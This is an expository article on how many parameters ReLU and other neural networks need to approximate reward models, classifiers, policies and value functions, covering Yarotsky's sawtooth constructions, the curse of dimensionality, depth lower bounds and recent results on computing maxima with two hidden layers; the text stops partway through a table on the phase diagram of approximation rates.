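# How Many Parameters a Neural Network Needs to Approximate Reward Functions and Policies

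## Networks, parameters and the functions to be approximated

Approximation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how closely functions from a simple family can match a more complicated function, and what resources this takes. The simple family used to be polynomials or splines (polynomial pieces joined end to end). Since the mid-2010s, much of the work has concerned deep neural networks, whose size is measured by their number of parameters, or adjustable values. This matters for AI alignment because developers use networks in place of functions that nobody can write down. A reward model, for instance, is a network that gives a prompt and a response a single score meant to match what people prefer. If the network is too small to approximate the right function well, more data and longer training will not fix that.

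### ReLU networks and their parameter count

A feed-forward network passes d input numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed function, the activation. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the activation is max(0, t), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output layer takes a weighted sum and adds a bias, with no activation.

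Such a network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, whose graph is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) gives the two-unit example max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2). Between x = 0 and x = 1, its graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Conversely, for every continuous piecewise linear function there is a ReLU network that computes it exactly.

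Three numbers describe the size of a network: the width W (units in the widest layer), the depth L (here, the number of hidden layers) and the parameter count P. When every unit feeds every unit of the next layer and all hidden layers have the same width, a formula in the survey by DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), *Neural Network Approximation*, gives the count for a single output:

P = (d + 1)W + W(W + 1)(L − 1) + (W + 1)

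With ten inputs and four hidden layers of width 64, this comes to 13,249.

| Connection | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 640 | 64 | 704 |
| Between hidden layers (three times) | 12,288 | 192 | 12,480 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Whole network | 12,992 | 257 | 13,249 |

Nearly all of the parameters are between the hidden layers, so W²L is a rough estimate of the count (16,384 here). Doubling the width almost quadruples the count, to 51,073, while doubling the depth raises it only to 29,889. The example network, though tiny by present standards, comes from *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which used width 64 and depth 4 for simulated reward models whose prompts were points in ten dimensions.

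Authors count depth and parameters differently. In the review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, L includes the output layer, so the same network has depth 5, though P is unchanged. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) counts one parameter for each edge and one for each computing unit in the network's graph, and lets connections skip layers; its example has 16 edges and 8 units, so 24 parameters. Petersen and Zech count only nonzero parameters, and count a weight shared by several connections once. The tent has five parameters by their rule and seven by the formula above. That difference doesn't matter for the tent, but it can be very large for a wide network in which most weights are zero, and a theorem that guarantees few nonzero weights may still require a very wide network.

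### The universal approximation theorem

Mathematicians have known since the late 1980s that some network can approximate any given continuous function to any desired accuracy. Petersen and Zech prove a version that is a special case of a theorem by Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of d-dimensional space, and any error ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output differs from f by less than ε at every point of the region. This holds for any reasonable activation that is not a polynomial, and fails for every polynomial. For example, if the activation is t², a network with one hidden layer can only compute polynomials of degree at most two, however wide it is.

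The theorem gives no size in advance, because the width it guarantees may depend on both f and ε. No bound that depends on ε and d alone covers all continuous functions. Almira, Lopez-de-Teruel and colleagues (2018), in *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks*, proved that some continuous functions are arbitrarily hard for ReLU networks to approximate. For any sequence of ReLU architectures, whatever their depths and widths, and any sequence of errors that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a continuous function that, for every k, the k-th architecture cannot approximate with less than the k-th error. For example, the errors could stay at 0.1 until the networks reach a trillion parameters, and some continuous function would then keep every smaller network in the sequence at an error of at least 0.1. There is still no such bound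 if the error is averaged over the region instead of measured at the worst point.

DeVore and colleagues point out that polynomials and splines are also universal approximators, so universality can hardly be the reason networks work well.

A parameter count also means little until the activation is fixed. Guliyev and Ismailov, whose result Almira and colleagues report, constructed an activation for which 3d + 2 hidden units (32 for ten inputs) can approximate every continuous function of d inputs on a bounded region to any accuracy. The exact digits of a few weights then have to encode the function. Nobody would use such an activation in practice. From here on, the activation is ReLU.

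### Classifiers, reward models, policies and value functions

The required network size therefore depends on further properties of the target function. Four kinds of function matter here. The theorems treat each function's input as a point in the d-dimensional unit cube, so an input such as text must first be converted into a list of d numbers.

A classifier assigns a label to each input, such as 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. The probability η(x) that the right label for x is 1 usually changes less abruptly than the label itself. The best classifier assigns the label 1 wherever η(x) exceeds one half.

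A reward model r(s, a) scores a response a to a prompt s. Its training data are comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The usual way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the log-odds of preferring one response to be the difference of the two scores. If a⁺ is the response that the person chose and a⁻ the one rejected, training on N comparisons minimizes

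loss(r) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

When two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. When the first score is higher by 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first response is 88%, and the loss is 0.13 if they do and 2.13 if they don't. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change it. Luo and colleagues rule out such shifts by requiring the scores for each prompt to sum to zero over the possible responses. No score can fit some patterns of preference, which a later section discusses.

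A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. A chatbot is a policy, with prompts as situations and responses as actions. Any reward model yields a simple policy, which is to take the action with the highest score. Luo and colleagues judge a reward model by the regret of that policy, which is the true reward of the best action minus the true reward of the chosen action, averaged over situations. Regret can be zero even when the scores are wrong, as long as the best action scores highest. The policy can be much less smooth than the scores, because where two actions tie, a tiny change in the situation can switch the choice from one to the other.

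A value function gives the total future reward to expect from a situation under some policy. The version that also fixes the first action is

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. If everything ends after one response, Q is just the expected reward. Over many steps it also depends on how the environment reacts and on what the policy does next, so a simple reward does not guarantee a simple value function.

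### Hölder smoothness

Most size theorems restrict the target by its smoothness, which they measure with a number β > 0. Write β = k + ρ, where k is a whole number (possibly zero) and ρ lies above 0 and is at most 1. A function belongs to the Hölder class with smoothness β and bound B if its partial derivatives up to order k (the function itself counts as order zero) never exceed B in size, and if each derivative D of order k satisfies

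|D(x) − D(y)| ≤ B‖x − y‖^ρ for all points x and y.

For β = 1 this means that the function is bounded and that its value changes by at most B times the distance moved, which is the Lipschitz condition. At every point, the graph stays outside the vertical double cone with its tip at that point and sides of slope B, so it can have corners but no jumps or vertical slopes. For β = 2 the same conditions apply to the slope. Near each point the graph then stays between two parabolas, one opening upward and one downward, that are tangent to it at that point. This rules out corners, although the curvature may still jump. Below β = 1 the graph may have vertical cusps, such as that of √|x| at zero, where β = 1/2.

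A score might penalize answers longer than half the maximum length. If x is the length as a fraction of the maximum, a penalty proportional to the excess gives −max(0, x − ½), which has a corner at x = ½ and smoothness β = 1. Squaring the excess gives −max(0, x − ½)², which has β = 2. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to −2 at x = ½.

A theorem about a Hölder class concerns the hardest functions in the class, so a particular function with low β can still be very easy to approximate. The penalty with the corner, for example, is exactly a ReLU network with one hidden unit, whereas no finite ReLU network equals the squared penalty, because it curves.

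Definitions in the literature differ slightly when β is a whole number. The definition above is from Jiao and colleagues. Luo and colleagues split β differently, so at β = 1 their definition requires a first derivative everywhere, which formally excludes the penalty with the corner. This makes little difference, because that penalty satisfies their condition for every β below 1.

### Worst-case error and average error

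A network g can be within ε of a target f in two senses. The worst-case error is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs. The average error, usually the root mean square, weights each input by its probability, so it also depends on the input distribution. A bound on the worst-case error also bounds the average error, but the average error can be small when the worst-case error is large. For example, a network that is off by 1 on one input in a million and exact on the rest has a root-mean-square error of 0.001 and a worst-case error of 1.

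For a reward model, a bound on the worst-case error also limits the error in predicted preferences. If every score is within ε of the true one, the difference between two scores is off by at most 2ε, and the predicted probability of a preference by at most ε/2. A bound on the average error guarantees this only for typical responses. A policy trained to maximize the score does not produce typical responses, because it moves toward whatever scores highest, including responses scored too high by mistake.

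Worst-case error is too strict a measure for functions that jump. A classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between classes, but a ReLU network is continuous, so its error must be about one half or more at some points near the boundary, however large the network is. The average error can still be made arbitrarily small, because the network can replace the jump with a steep ramp that is wrong only on a thin strip around the boundary. Results about classifiers and policies therefore tend to use average error or count wrong decisions, while many results about smooth functions use worst-case error.

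### Approximation, estimation and optimization

A trained network can miss its target for three reasons, which Jiao and colleagues separate in one inequality. Let R(g) be the expected loss of a network g on new data, R̂(g) its average loss on the training data and R* the lowest expected loss that any function could reach. If training returns the network ĝ from a given architecture, then

R(ĝ) − R* ≤ [min R(g) − R*] + 2 max |R(g) − R̂(g)| + [R̂(ĝ) − min R̂(g)],

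where g ranges over everything that the architecture can compute. (Strictly, each minimum is an infimum and the maximum a supremum.) The first bracket is the approximation error, what the best available network still gets wrong. The middle term is the estimation error, which comes from having finitely many examples; other authors call it statistical, stochastic or generalization error. The last bracket is the optimization error, the amount by which training falls short of the best fit to its own data.

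Adding parameters lowers the approximation error but raises the standard bound on the estimation error. As Petersen and Zech derive it, that bound grows roughly like √(P/n) for P parameters and n examples, ignoring logarithms and the effect of depth. With 13,249 parameters and 10,000 comparisons, the ratio is already above 1, and for a loss of ordinary size the bound gives no useful guarantee. Petersen and Zech note that such an upper bound does not prove that learning must fail, and networks with more parameters than examples often predict well.

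The optimization error was added to the scheme later. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, argued that the balance between approximation and estimation error describes small problems, and that in large ones the computing time of the training algorithm changes the trade-off. How much the optimization error matters for today's networks is less clear. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) treats it as often negligible, because networks with many spare parameters reach training losses close to zero. Jiao and colleagues are more cautious, because the loss is not convex in the weights and training may converge far from the best fit. Both can be right, but the evidence of near-zero losses comes from oversized networks. Training is most likely to miss the good weights in the smallest network that suffices, because it has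 few parameters to spare.

Theorems about network size concern only the approximation error. They assume full knowledge of the target function f and establish only whether good weights exist. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021), for example, states that its analysis does not depend on the data or the learning algorithm. A proof that P parameters are too few for some target therefore holds for every training method, but training may still fail to find good weights when P parameters are provably enough.

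Given a class of target functions on the d-dimensional unit cube, an error measure and a tolerance ε, what is the smallest P for which some ReLU architecture with P parameters can approximate every target in the class to within ε? The architecture must be the same for all targets, but its weights can be chosen separately for each one.

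## How ReLU networks approximate smooth functions

A ReLU network can approximate a function of one variable by connecting points on its graph with straight lines. For example, if the function has Lipschitz constant 1 and we split the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts, the lines connecting the function's values at the eleven endpoints stay within 0.1 of the function. One hidden layer of ten units computes these lines, because each unit adds one change of slope.

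Joining points with straight lines isn't enough when the target has more variables or is smoother. In ten dimensions, the network has to confine each piece to a small region in all ten coordinates, and the natural way to do that is to multiply ten one-dimensional bumps. Matching a smooth function also takes fewer parameters with curved polynomial pieces than with linear ones, and computing those polynomials requires multiplication. But a ReLU network can only add, rescale and cut off at zero. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed how such a network can multiply to high accuracy with very few parameters, and many later constructions start from his.

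### Squaring with sawteeth

The building block is the tent function g from the previous section, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Yarotsky writes g with three ReLUs, and the third only keeps it at zero for x > 1.

Feeding the output of one tent function, g, into another produces two teeth. As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the output of the second tent traces a complete tooth. As x goes from ½ to 1, g(x) falls from 1 to 0, and the output traces another. Each further tent doubles the number of teeth, so composing k tents gives a sawtooth gₖ with 2^(k−1) teeth of height 1, using only k hidden layers of three units each.

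To get x² from sawteeth, start with the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It lies above x², and the gap is largest in the middle, where it is ¼. Subtracting a tent of height ¼ closes the gap there. What remains is two shorter lines, one on each half of the interval, and each lies above x² by at most 1/16, again in its middle. The two gaps are equally large because x² curves by the same amount everywhere, so a sawtooth with two equal teeth of height 1/16 closes both. Four teeth of height 1/64 close the next four gaps, and so on:

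x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₖ(x)/4^k, with an error of at most 4^(−(k+1)).

| k | Straight pieces | Largest error on [0, 1] | Value at x = 0.3 (correct: 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/64 ≈ 0.0156 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/256 ≈ 0.0039 | 0.09375 |

Jiao and colleagues fit the whole sum into a network of width 5. Each layer uses three units for the current tent, one to pass x along and one to keep the running total. Each extra layer adds 30 parameters and divides the error by four, so an error below 10⁻¹² requires 19 hidden layers and 556 parameters. The network's function has 524,288 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need about one unit for each piece, or about 1.6 million parameters in total.

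### Products and local polynomials

Products follow from squares, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). The squaring network only works for inputs between 0 and 1, so Yarotsky rescales. For x and y between −1 and 1,

xy = 2[ (|x + y|/2)² − (|x|/2)² − (|y|/2)² ].

A ReLU network computes absolute values exactly, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). Three squaring networks side by side can therefore approximate the product xy, with at most six times the error of one squaring network. For k = 5, this bound is about 0.0015. If x or y is zero, the output is exactly zero, because the squaring network returns 0 at 0 and the other two terms cancel. To multiply more than two numbers, the network multiplies the first by the product of the rest. If no factor is larger than 1, the errors from each step roughly add up.

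Once the network can multiply, it can imitate a classical approximation method. The method lays a grid over the unit cube, with N + 1 points along each axis, and centers a bump on each grid point. In one dimension, the bump is a trapezoid that equals 1 up to a third of the way to the next grid point, then falls linearly to 0 at two thirds of the way. Each trapezoid falls where its neighbor rises, so the trapezoids sum to 1 everywhere. In d dimensions, each bump is the product of d trapezoids, one for each coordinate, and these bumps also sum to 1 everywhere.

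The next step uses the Taylor polynomial of the target f at each grid point. For a whole number β, this is the polynomial of degree β − 1 that matches f's value and its derivatives up to order β − 1 at that point. For β = 1 it is the value of f, and for β = 2 it is the tangent plane, given by the value and the d slopes. The approximation multiplies each polynomial by the bump at its grid point and adds the results. At any input, this sum is a weighted average of the Taylor polynomials from at most 2^d nearby grid points, so its error is no larger than the largest error among those polynomials.

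The network has parallel subnetworks, one for each product of a bump and a monomial (a single term of the polynomial, such as x₁x₂). The output layer multiplies each result by its Taylor coefficient and adds them up. The subnetworks' multiplication is approximate, but it gives exactly zero when any factor is zero, so each subnetwork adds nothing outside its own bump. Only the Taylor coefficients in the output layer depend on f, so all other weights are the same for every target function in the class.

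### Counting the parameters

If the grid spacing is h, the Taylor polynomial of a function with smoothness β is off by an amount proportional to h^β. An error of ε therefore requires a spacing of about ε^(1/β). The unit cube contains (1/h)^d cells with sides of length h, which makes about ε^(−d/β) cells. Each cell needs a number of subnetworks that depends only on d and β, and each subnetwork needs a number of layers and parameters proportional to ln(1/ε), because each extra layer of the squaring network divides its error by four. Yarotsky's theorem puts this together. For every whole number β there is a ReLU architecture that can approximate every function in the class to within ε, with

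P ≤ c · ε^(−d/β) · (ln(1/ε) + 1)

and a depth of at most c · (ln(1/ε) + 1), where c depends on d and β but not on ε.

The logarithm in the parameter count can be avoided. In Yarotsky's network, every cell has its own multiplication machinery, although an input lies in only one cell. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019) show in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* that the network can first select the coefficients for the input's cell and then evaluate a single polynomial. It then needs only one copy of the multiplication machinery instead of ε^(−d/β) copies, which reduces the parameter count to a constant times ε^(−d/β). Their construction also works for every β > 0, including fractions.

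Yarotsky counts only the connections present in his network, and a fully connected version would have roughly the square of that many weights. Yang (2024) proves in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions using deep ReLU neural networks* that fully connected networks of width W and depth L can achieve an error proportional to (WL)^(−2β/d) once they are wide and deep enough. Since W²L² is at least as large as W²L, which is roughly P, the error is at most a constant times P^(−β/d), the same rate as Yarotsky's but with every weight counted.

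By this formula, the error bound falls slowly as parameters are added. With ten inputs and β = 1, doubling the number of parameters lowers the bound by only 7%, and halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many parameters. With β = 2, halving it takes 32 times as many.

### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose the tolerance is ε = 0.1. For β = 1, the cells have sides of length 0.1, so there are ten along each axis and 10^d in all. For β = 2, the sides can be about 0.32 long, which reduces the number of cells to 10^(d/2). The table sets the constant c to 1 in its third column and then shows what the construction uses.

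| d | β | Cells by the formula, ε^(−d/β) | Taylor coefficients in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10² | 225 |
| 10 | 1 | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | 1 | 10²⁰ | 4 × 10⁴² |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 48 |
| 10 | 2 | 10⁵ | 10¹³ |
| 20 | 2 | 10¹⁰ | 10³¹ |

When β = 1, each extra input multiplies the formula's parameter count by ten. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Greater smoothness slows the growth, but it affects the count only through the ratio d/β, so the count is the same for twenty inputs with β = 2 as for ten inputs with β = 1.

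A language model represents a text by a vector, or embedding, typically with thousands of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells. Loosening the tolerance to ε = 0.5 still gives about 10¹²³³. Assuming more smoothness doesn't help much either. At ε = 0.1, β would have to be about 341 to bring ε^(−d/β) down to a trillion, and a polynomial of degree 340 in 4,096 variables has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ coefficients, which is too many to handle even for a single cell. The theorem therefore gives no usable guarantee for inputs of this kind. It covers the hardest functions in the class and inputs that fill the whole cube. A later section deals with simpler targets and inputs.

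The last column of the table shows why the constant also matters. The column is for functions f whose partial derivatives up to order β are all at most 1 in size. Near a grid point, each coordinate differs from the grid point's by at most 2/(3N), and these differences add up over the d coordinates, so the Taylor error can reach (2d/(3N))^β/β!. With ten inputs and β = 1, keeping this error below 0.1 takes 68 grid points along each axis instead of ten, for a total of 68¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁸. The constant is therefore also exponential in d.

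The count also depends on details that the exponent doesn't include. If the gradient of f has length at most 1, a stricter condition than the same limit on each partial derivative, 23 points along each axis are enough, and the total drops to 4 × 10¹³. Yarotsky's published constants are looser, partly because he adds up the errors of all 2^d overlapping bumps when a weighted average would be enough. They give 204,801 points along each axis and about 10⁵³ in total. So for the same d, β and ε, the count ranges from 10¹⁰ to 10⁵³, depending on how one handles the constant.

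De Ryck, Lanthaler and Mishra (2021) object in *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* that most theorems describe how the size grows as ε tends to zero, whereas a user needs explicit constants to know how large a network to build for a given ε. Such constants exist for ReLU networks, but they are large. Jiao and colleagues present a theorem in which the constant in front of the error is a power of d for fixed β, rather than exponential in d as in an earlier theorem, but the width still contains a factor of 3^d. With ten inputs and β = 1, the narrowest network that the theorem covers has a width of about 67 million.

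Each of these counts is a size that a particular proof shows to be sufficient, not the minimum. The next section covers lower bounds, which limit how much smaller a network could be.

### Comparison with splines and wavelets

Piecewise polynomials on a fixed grid have the same rate ε^(−d/β) as Yarotsky's network, and so do wavelets (short wave-shaped functions at many positions and scales, which are added up to match the target). The network is in effect a spline method built from ReLUs. Only its output weights depend on f, and they are multiples of the values and derivatives of f at the grid points, so the approximation to a sum of two functions is the sum of their approximations. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk recall a classical result: with P parameters, no method that is linear in this sense can guarantee an error that falls faster than P^(−β/d) over the whole class. Very deep networks of a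 different design can halve the exponent, but they have a drawback that the next section describes.

In one variable, as DeVore and colleagues explain, a ReLU network with a single hidden layer is essentially a linear spline whose breakpoints can move. Its error falls as P^(−β) up to β = 2, but further smoothness does not improve the rate because the pieces are straight. A deep ReLU network also has only straight pieces, yet its rate keeps improving with β because, as in the squaring network, a few parameters can produce enough pieces to approximate a curve closely. This is an advantage only over linear splines, since a spline made of polynomials of degree β − 1 has the same rate without any depth.

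Movable breakpoints help with functions that are rough in only a few places. For example, √x is vertical at zero and smooth elsewhere. Joining points on its curve with straight lines over 100 equal parts leaves a maximum error of 0.025, which occurs in the first part, and halving that error takes 400 parts. DeVore and colleagues describe putting half of the breakpoints near zero and spreading the rest evenly, so that the error shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the number of breakpoints. But splines with movable breakpoints can do this too, and wavelet methods get a similar effect by keeping only the wavelets that the target needs. According to Yang, piecewise polynomials on a fixed grid are good enough when the error measure is no stricter than the smoothness measure, as with the worst-case error and the Hölder classes used here, but the grid has to adapt to the function when the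 error measure is stricter. This happens, for instance, when one knows only the average size of a function's slope but wants to limit the worst-case error.

### Other activations

Replacing ReLU with another piecewise linear activation changes little. Yarotsky proves that if the activation is continuous and has finitely many breakpoints, a network that uses it can reproduce any ReLU network on a bounded region, using the same depth and at most four times as many weights.

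Smooth activations leave the exponent d/β unchanged too. Yarotsky notes that for networks with a smooth activation and one hidden layer, mathematicians already knew the size to be about ε^(−d/β). What changes is the cost of multiplication. GELU, an activation common in language models, is t · Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Its graph resembles that of ReLU with the corner rounded off. Because it curves at zero, two units are enough for a square:

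x² ≈ (R²/√(2/π)) · [GELU(2x/R) − 2 GELU(x/R)].

For small arguments, GELU is nearly a straight line plus a parabola. The subtraction cancels the line, and the factor in front scales the parabola back up. At x = 1 the error is about 0.012 for R = 10 and 0.00012 for R = 100. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (Yakovlev and Puchkin, 2025) proves that this construction reaches any accuracy with at most six nonzero weights, and that a product of two numbers takes at most twelve. The stacked sawtooth functions are then unnecessary, so the logarithm in the size of each subnetwork disappears.

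This requires large weights. For R = 100 the output weights are already about 12,500 and 25,000 in magnitude, and the network subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it has to compute them to many digits. If the weights must stay bounded, the advantage shrinks. *Rational Neural Networks have Expressivity Advantages* (2026) proves that, with bounded weights, networks using GELU or similar activations must grow at least in proportion to log(1/ε) to approximate some functions, including |x|. A ReLU network computes |x| exactly with two units, because |x| is piecewise linear like ReLU itself.

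For tanh, an S-shaped activation that levels off at −1 and 1, De Ryck and colleagues obtain powers of x by similar subtractions. Tanh networks with two hidden layers can then match or beat the rates of much deeper ReLU networks, again with weights that grow as the error shrinks. Jiao and colleagues also prove a theorem for tanh networks that must match the derivatives of f up to order k as well as its values. The exponent then rises from d/β to slightly more than d/(β − k). With ten inputs, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, matching the first derivatives (k = 1) as well as the values raises the parameter count from about 10⁵ to more than 10¹⁰, ignoring constants.

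## Depth, lower bounds and the precision of weights

### Linear pieces

In a network with one input and one hidden layer of m units, each unit bends the graph at one point, so the output has at most m + 1 straight pieces. One layer is also enough for any graph of this kind. For a function on an interval starting at 0, with breakpoints a₁, …, aₙ and slopes α₀, …, αₙ between them, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses the standard formula

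f(x) = f(0) + α₀x + Σ (αᵢ − αᵢ₋₁) · max(0, x − aᵢ).

A network of width 2 with 2n + 1 hidden layers can also represent the same function. The parameter count is proportional to n in both cases. Adding depth doesn't improve this scaling when the graph is arbitrary, because the breakpoints and slopes are independent and their number is proportional to n.

Depth saves many parameters when the graph repeats a pattern. On an interval where every output of one layer is a straight line, each of the m units in the next layer computes a line cut off at zero, which bends at most once, so the layer splits the interval into at most m + 1 parts. L layers can therefore produce at most (m + 1)^L pieces. Zigzags come close to this limit because m units can compute a zigzag with m pieces, and stacking L copies produces m^L pieces. Ten layers of ten units have 1,021 parameters and can produce ten billion pieces,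 but the pieces cannot all be chosen independently because those parameters determine all of them.

Matus Telgarsky used this count in 2016 to prove that some functions need depth. The sawtooth built from k tents has 2^k pieces and swings between 0 and 1. If a network approximates it with error below ½ everywhere, the network's output is above ½ at every peak and below ½ at every low point, so its graph crosses the height ½ at least 2^k times. A straight piece crosses that height at most once, so (m + 1)^L must be at least 2^k. For k = 100, a network with 100 hidden layers of three units each can produce the sawtooth exactly. Approximating it within ½ requires a width of at least 1,023 with ten hidden layers and about 10³⁰ with one.

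Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, points out that such examples are weak because the target's Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth. The sawtooth for k = 100 has slopes of 2¹⁰⁰. If we shrink it until its slopes are 1, it never rises above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the constant 0 approximates it almost perfectly. Telgarsky's theorem doesn't settle whether functions that change at a moderate rate also need depth.

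Depth helps with smooth functions because approximating a curve closely takes many straight pieces. On an interval of length h, the best straight-line approximation to x² has a maximum error of h²/8. An error of at most 10⁻¹² on the unit interval therefore requires at least 353,554 pieces, and the limit of (m + 1)^L pieces gives the minimum width m for each depth L.

| Hidden layers | Smallest width that the piece count allows |
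|---|---|
| 1 | 353,553 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | 70 |

The squaring network in the previous section needs a width of only 5, with 19 hidden layers. In general, the width must grow at least in proportion to ε^(−1/(2L)) if the depth is fixed at L, whereas depth growing as log(1/ε) is enough if the width is fixed.

Also in 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved a separation that depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of oscillations along a line. For every large enough d, they constructed a function of d inputs and a probability distribution over those inputs. A network with two hidden layers can express the function with a width that is a fixed power of d. With one hidden layer, the average squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width is exponential in d, however large the weights are. But Eldan and Shamir designed both the function and the distribution for the proof,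 and their theorem compares only one hidden layer with two, so it doesn't show whether more layers would help further.

### The maximum of n numbers

The maximum of n numbers never changes by more than the largest change in any input, so it has none of the steepness of the sawtooth. It also matters for ReLU networks in general, because they compute continuous piecewise linear functions, and Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every such function of d inputs is a sum of terms of the form ±max, where each maximum is over d + 1 linear functions. A depth that is enough for all maxima is therefore enough to compute every continuous piecewise linear function exactly.

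A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers with one hidden layer, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁). Repeatedly taking the maximum of pairs extends this to n numbers with log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. Mukherjee and Basu showed in 2017 that one hidden layer is not enough for three numbers, and Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella later conjectured that no ReLU network can compute the maximum of n numbers with fewer layers than the pairwise method.

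In 2025, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a network that computes the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers. In July 2026, Rueß and colleagues used a computer search to extend this to twelve numbers (*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*). Three months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of n numbers for any n, and hence every function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute (*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*).

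| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues | Brunck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 numbers | 5 | 12 | any n |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 | any n |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 | any n |

The proof translates functions into shapes. The maximum corresponds to a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their analogue in more dimensions), and a suitable unit in the second hidden layer corresponds to a pyramid whose base is a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional analogue. Brunck and colleagues write the simplex as a combination of such pyramids, some with negative coefficients, plus lower-dimensional leftovers, which they treat the same way. They developed the proof with the help of AI models, one of which also translated a version of the proof into the proof-checking language Lean.

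*A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a network for the maximum of six numbers that is small enough to write down. It places the numbers at the corners of a hexagon, and its first layer computes the maximum of each pair of corners that are one or two steps apart. Its second layer takes the absolute values of 39 combinations of these twelve maxima. The absolute values are added with signs chosen so that everything cancels except what is needed to give the maximum of all six numbers. The hidden layers have widths 17 and 41.

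The general construction is far larger. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives explicit widths for a network with two hidden layers that takes n numbers, with about n²/2 units in the first layer and 2^O(n log n) in the second. The second layer has 315,872 units for six numbers and about 1.25 trillion for ten. A tournament among ten numbers uses four hidden layers but only 31 units in total.

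Nobody knows how much smaller a two-layer network could be, but it can't be as narrow as a tournament. Safran proved that two hidden layers need a width of roughly n²/8, which is at least 124,749 units for a thousand numbers. The tournament for a thousand numbers has ten hidden layers, the widest with 1,500 units. For three hidden layers and very large n, Safran's lower bound is 0.1 · n^(4/3), and it falls toward n as depth grows. Exact computation never needs more than two hidden layers, but adding layers can greatly reduce the width.

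The two-layer result also depends on which numbers are allowed as weights. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved that the old conjecture is true for integer weights. Computers store weights as binary fractions, which are integers divided by a power of two. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved in 2025 that networks with such weights need at least log₃ n hidden layers, so two hidden layers are not enough to compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly. Brunck and colleagues explain that two layers require division by every prime up to about √n, and their own construction divides by n!.

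Cheng (2026) shows in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* that two hidden layers with integer weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, so weights that are binary fractions are enough to compute the maximum itself. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple of the maximum that integer weights can compute is either two or six, and it is still open whether binary fractions are enough.

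These obstacles hardly matter for approximation, since replacing ⅙ with a nearby binary fraction changes the output very little. But the number of parameters needed to approximate a smooth function depends strongly on the precision of the weights.

### The phase diagram

The networks of the previous section reach an error proportional to P^(−β/d), so their size grows as ε^(−d/β). *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) showed that very deep networks can improve on this rate when β is at most 1, and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the result to every β > 0. They arrange the possible rates in a phase diagram, where a line separates two different kinds of network. The table sets all constants to 1 and ignores logarithms in the depth of the faster networks.

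| Error falls as | Depth grows as | P for d = 10, β = 1, ε = 0.1 | Weights as the target changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P^(−β/d) | log P | 10 billion | can change continuously |
| P^(−1.5β/d) | √P | 4.6 million | must jump |
| P^(−2β/d) | P | 100,000 | must jump |
| faster | impossible | | |

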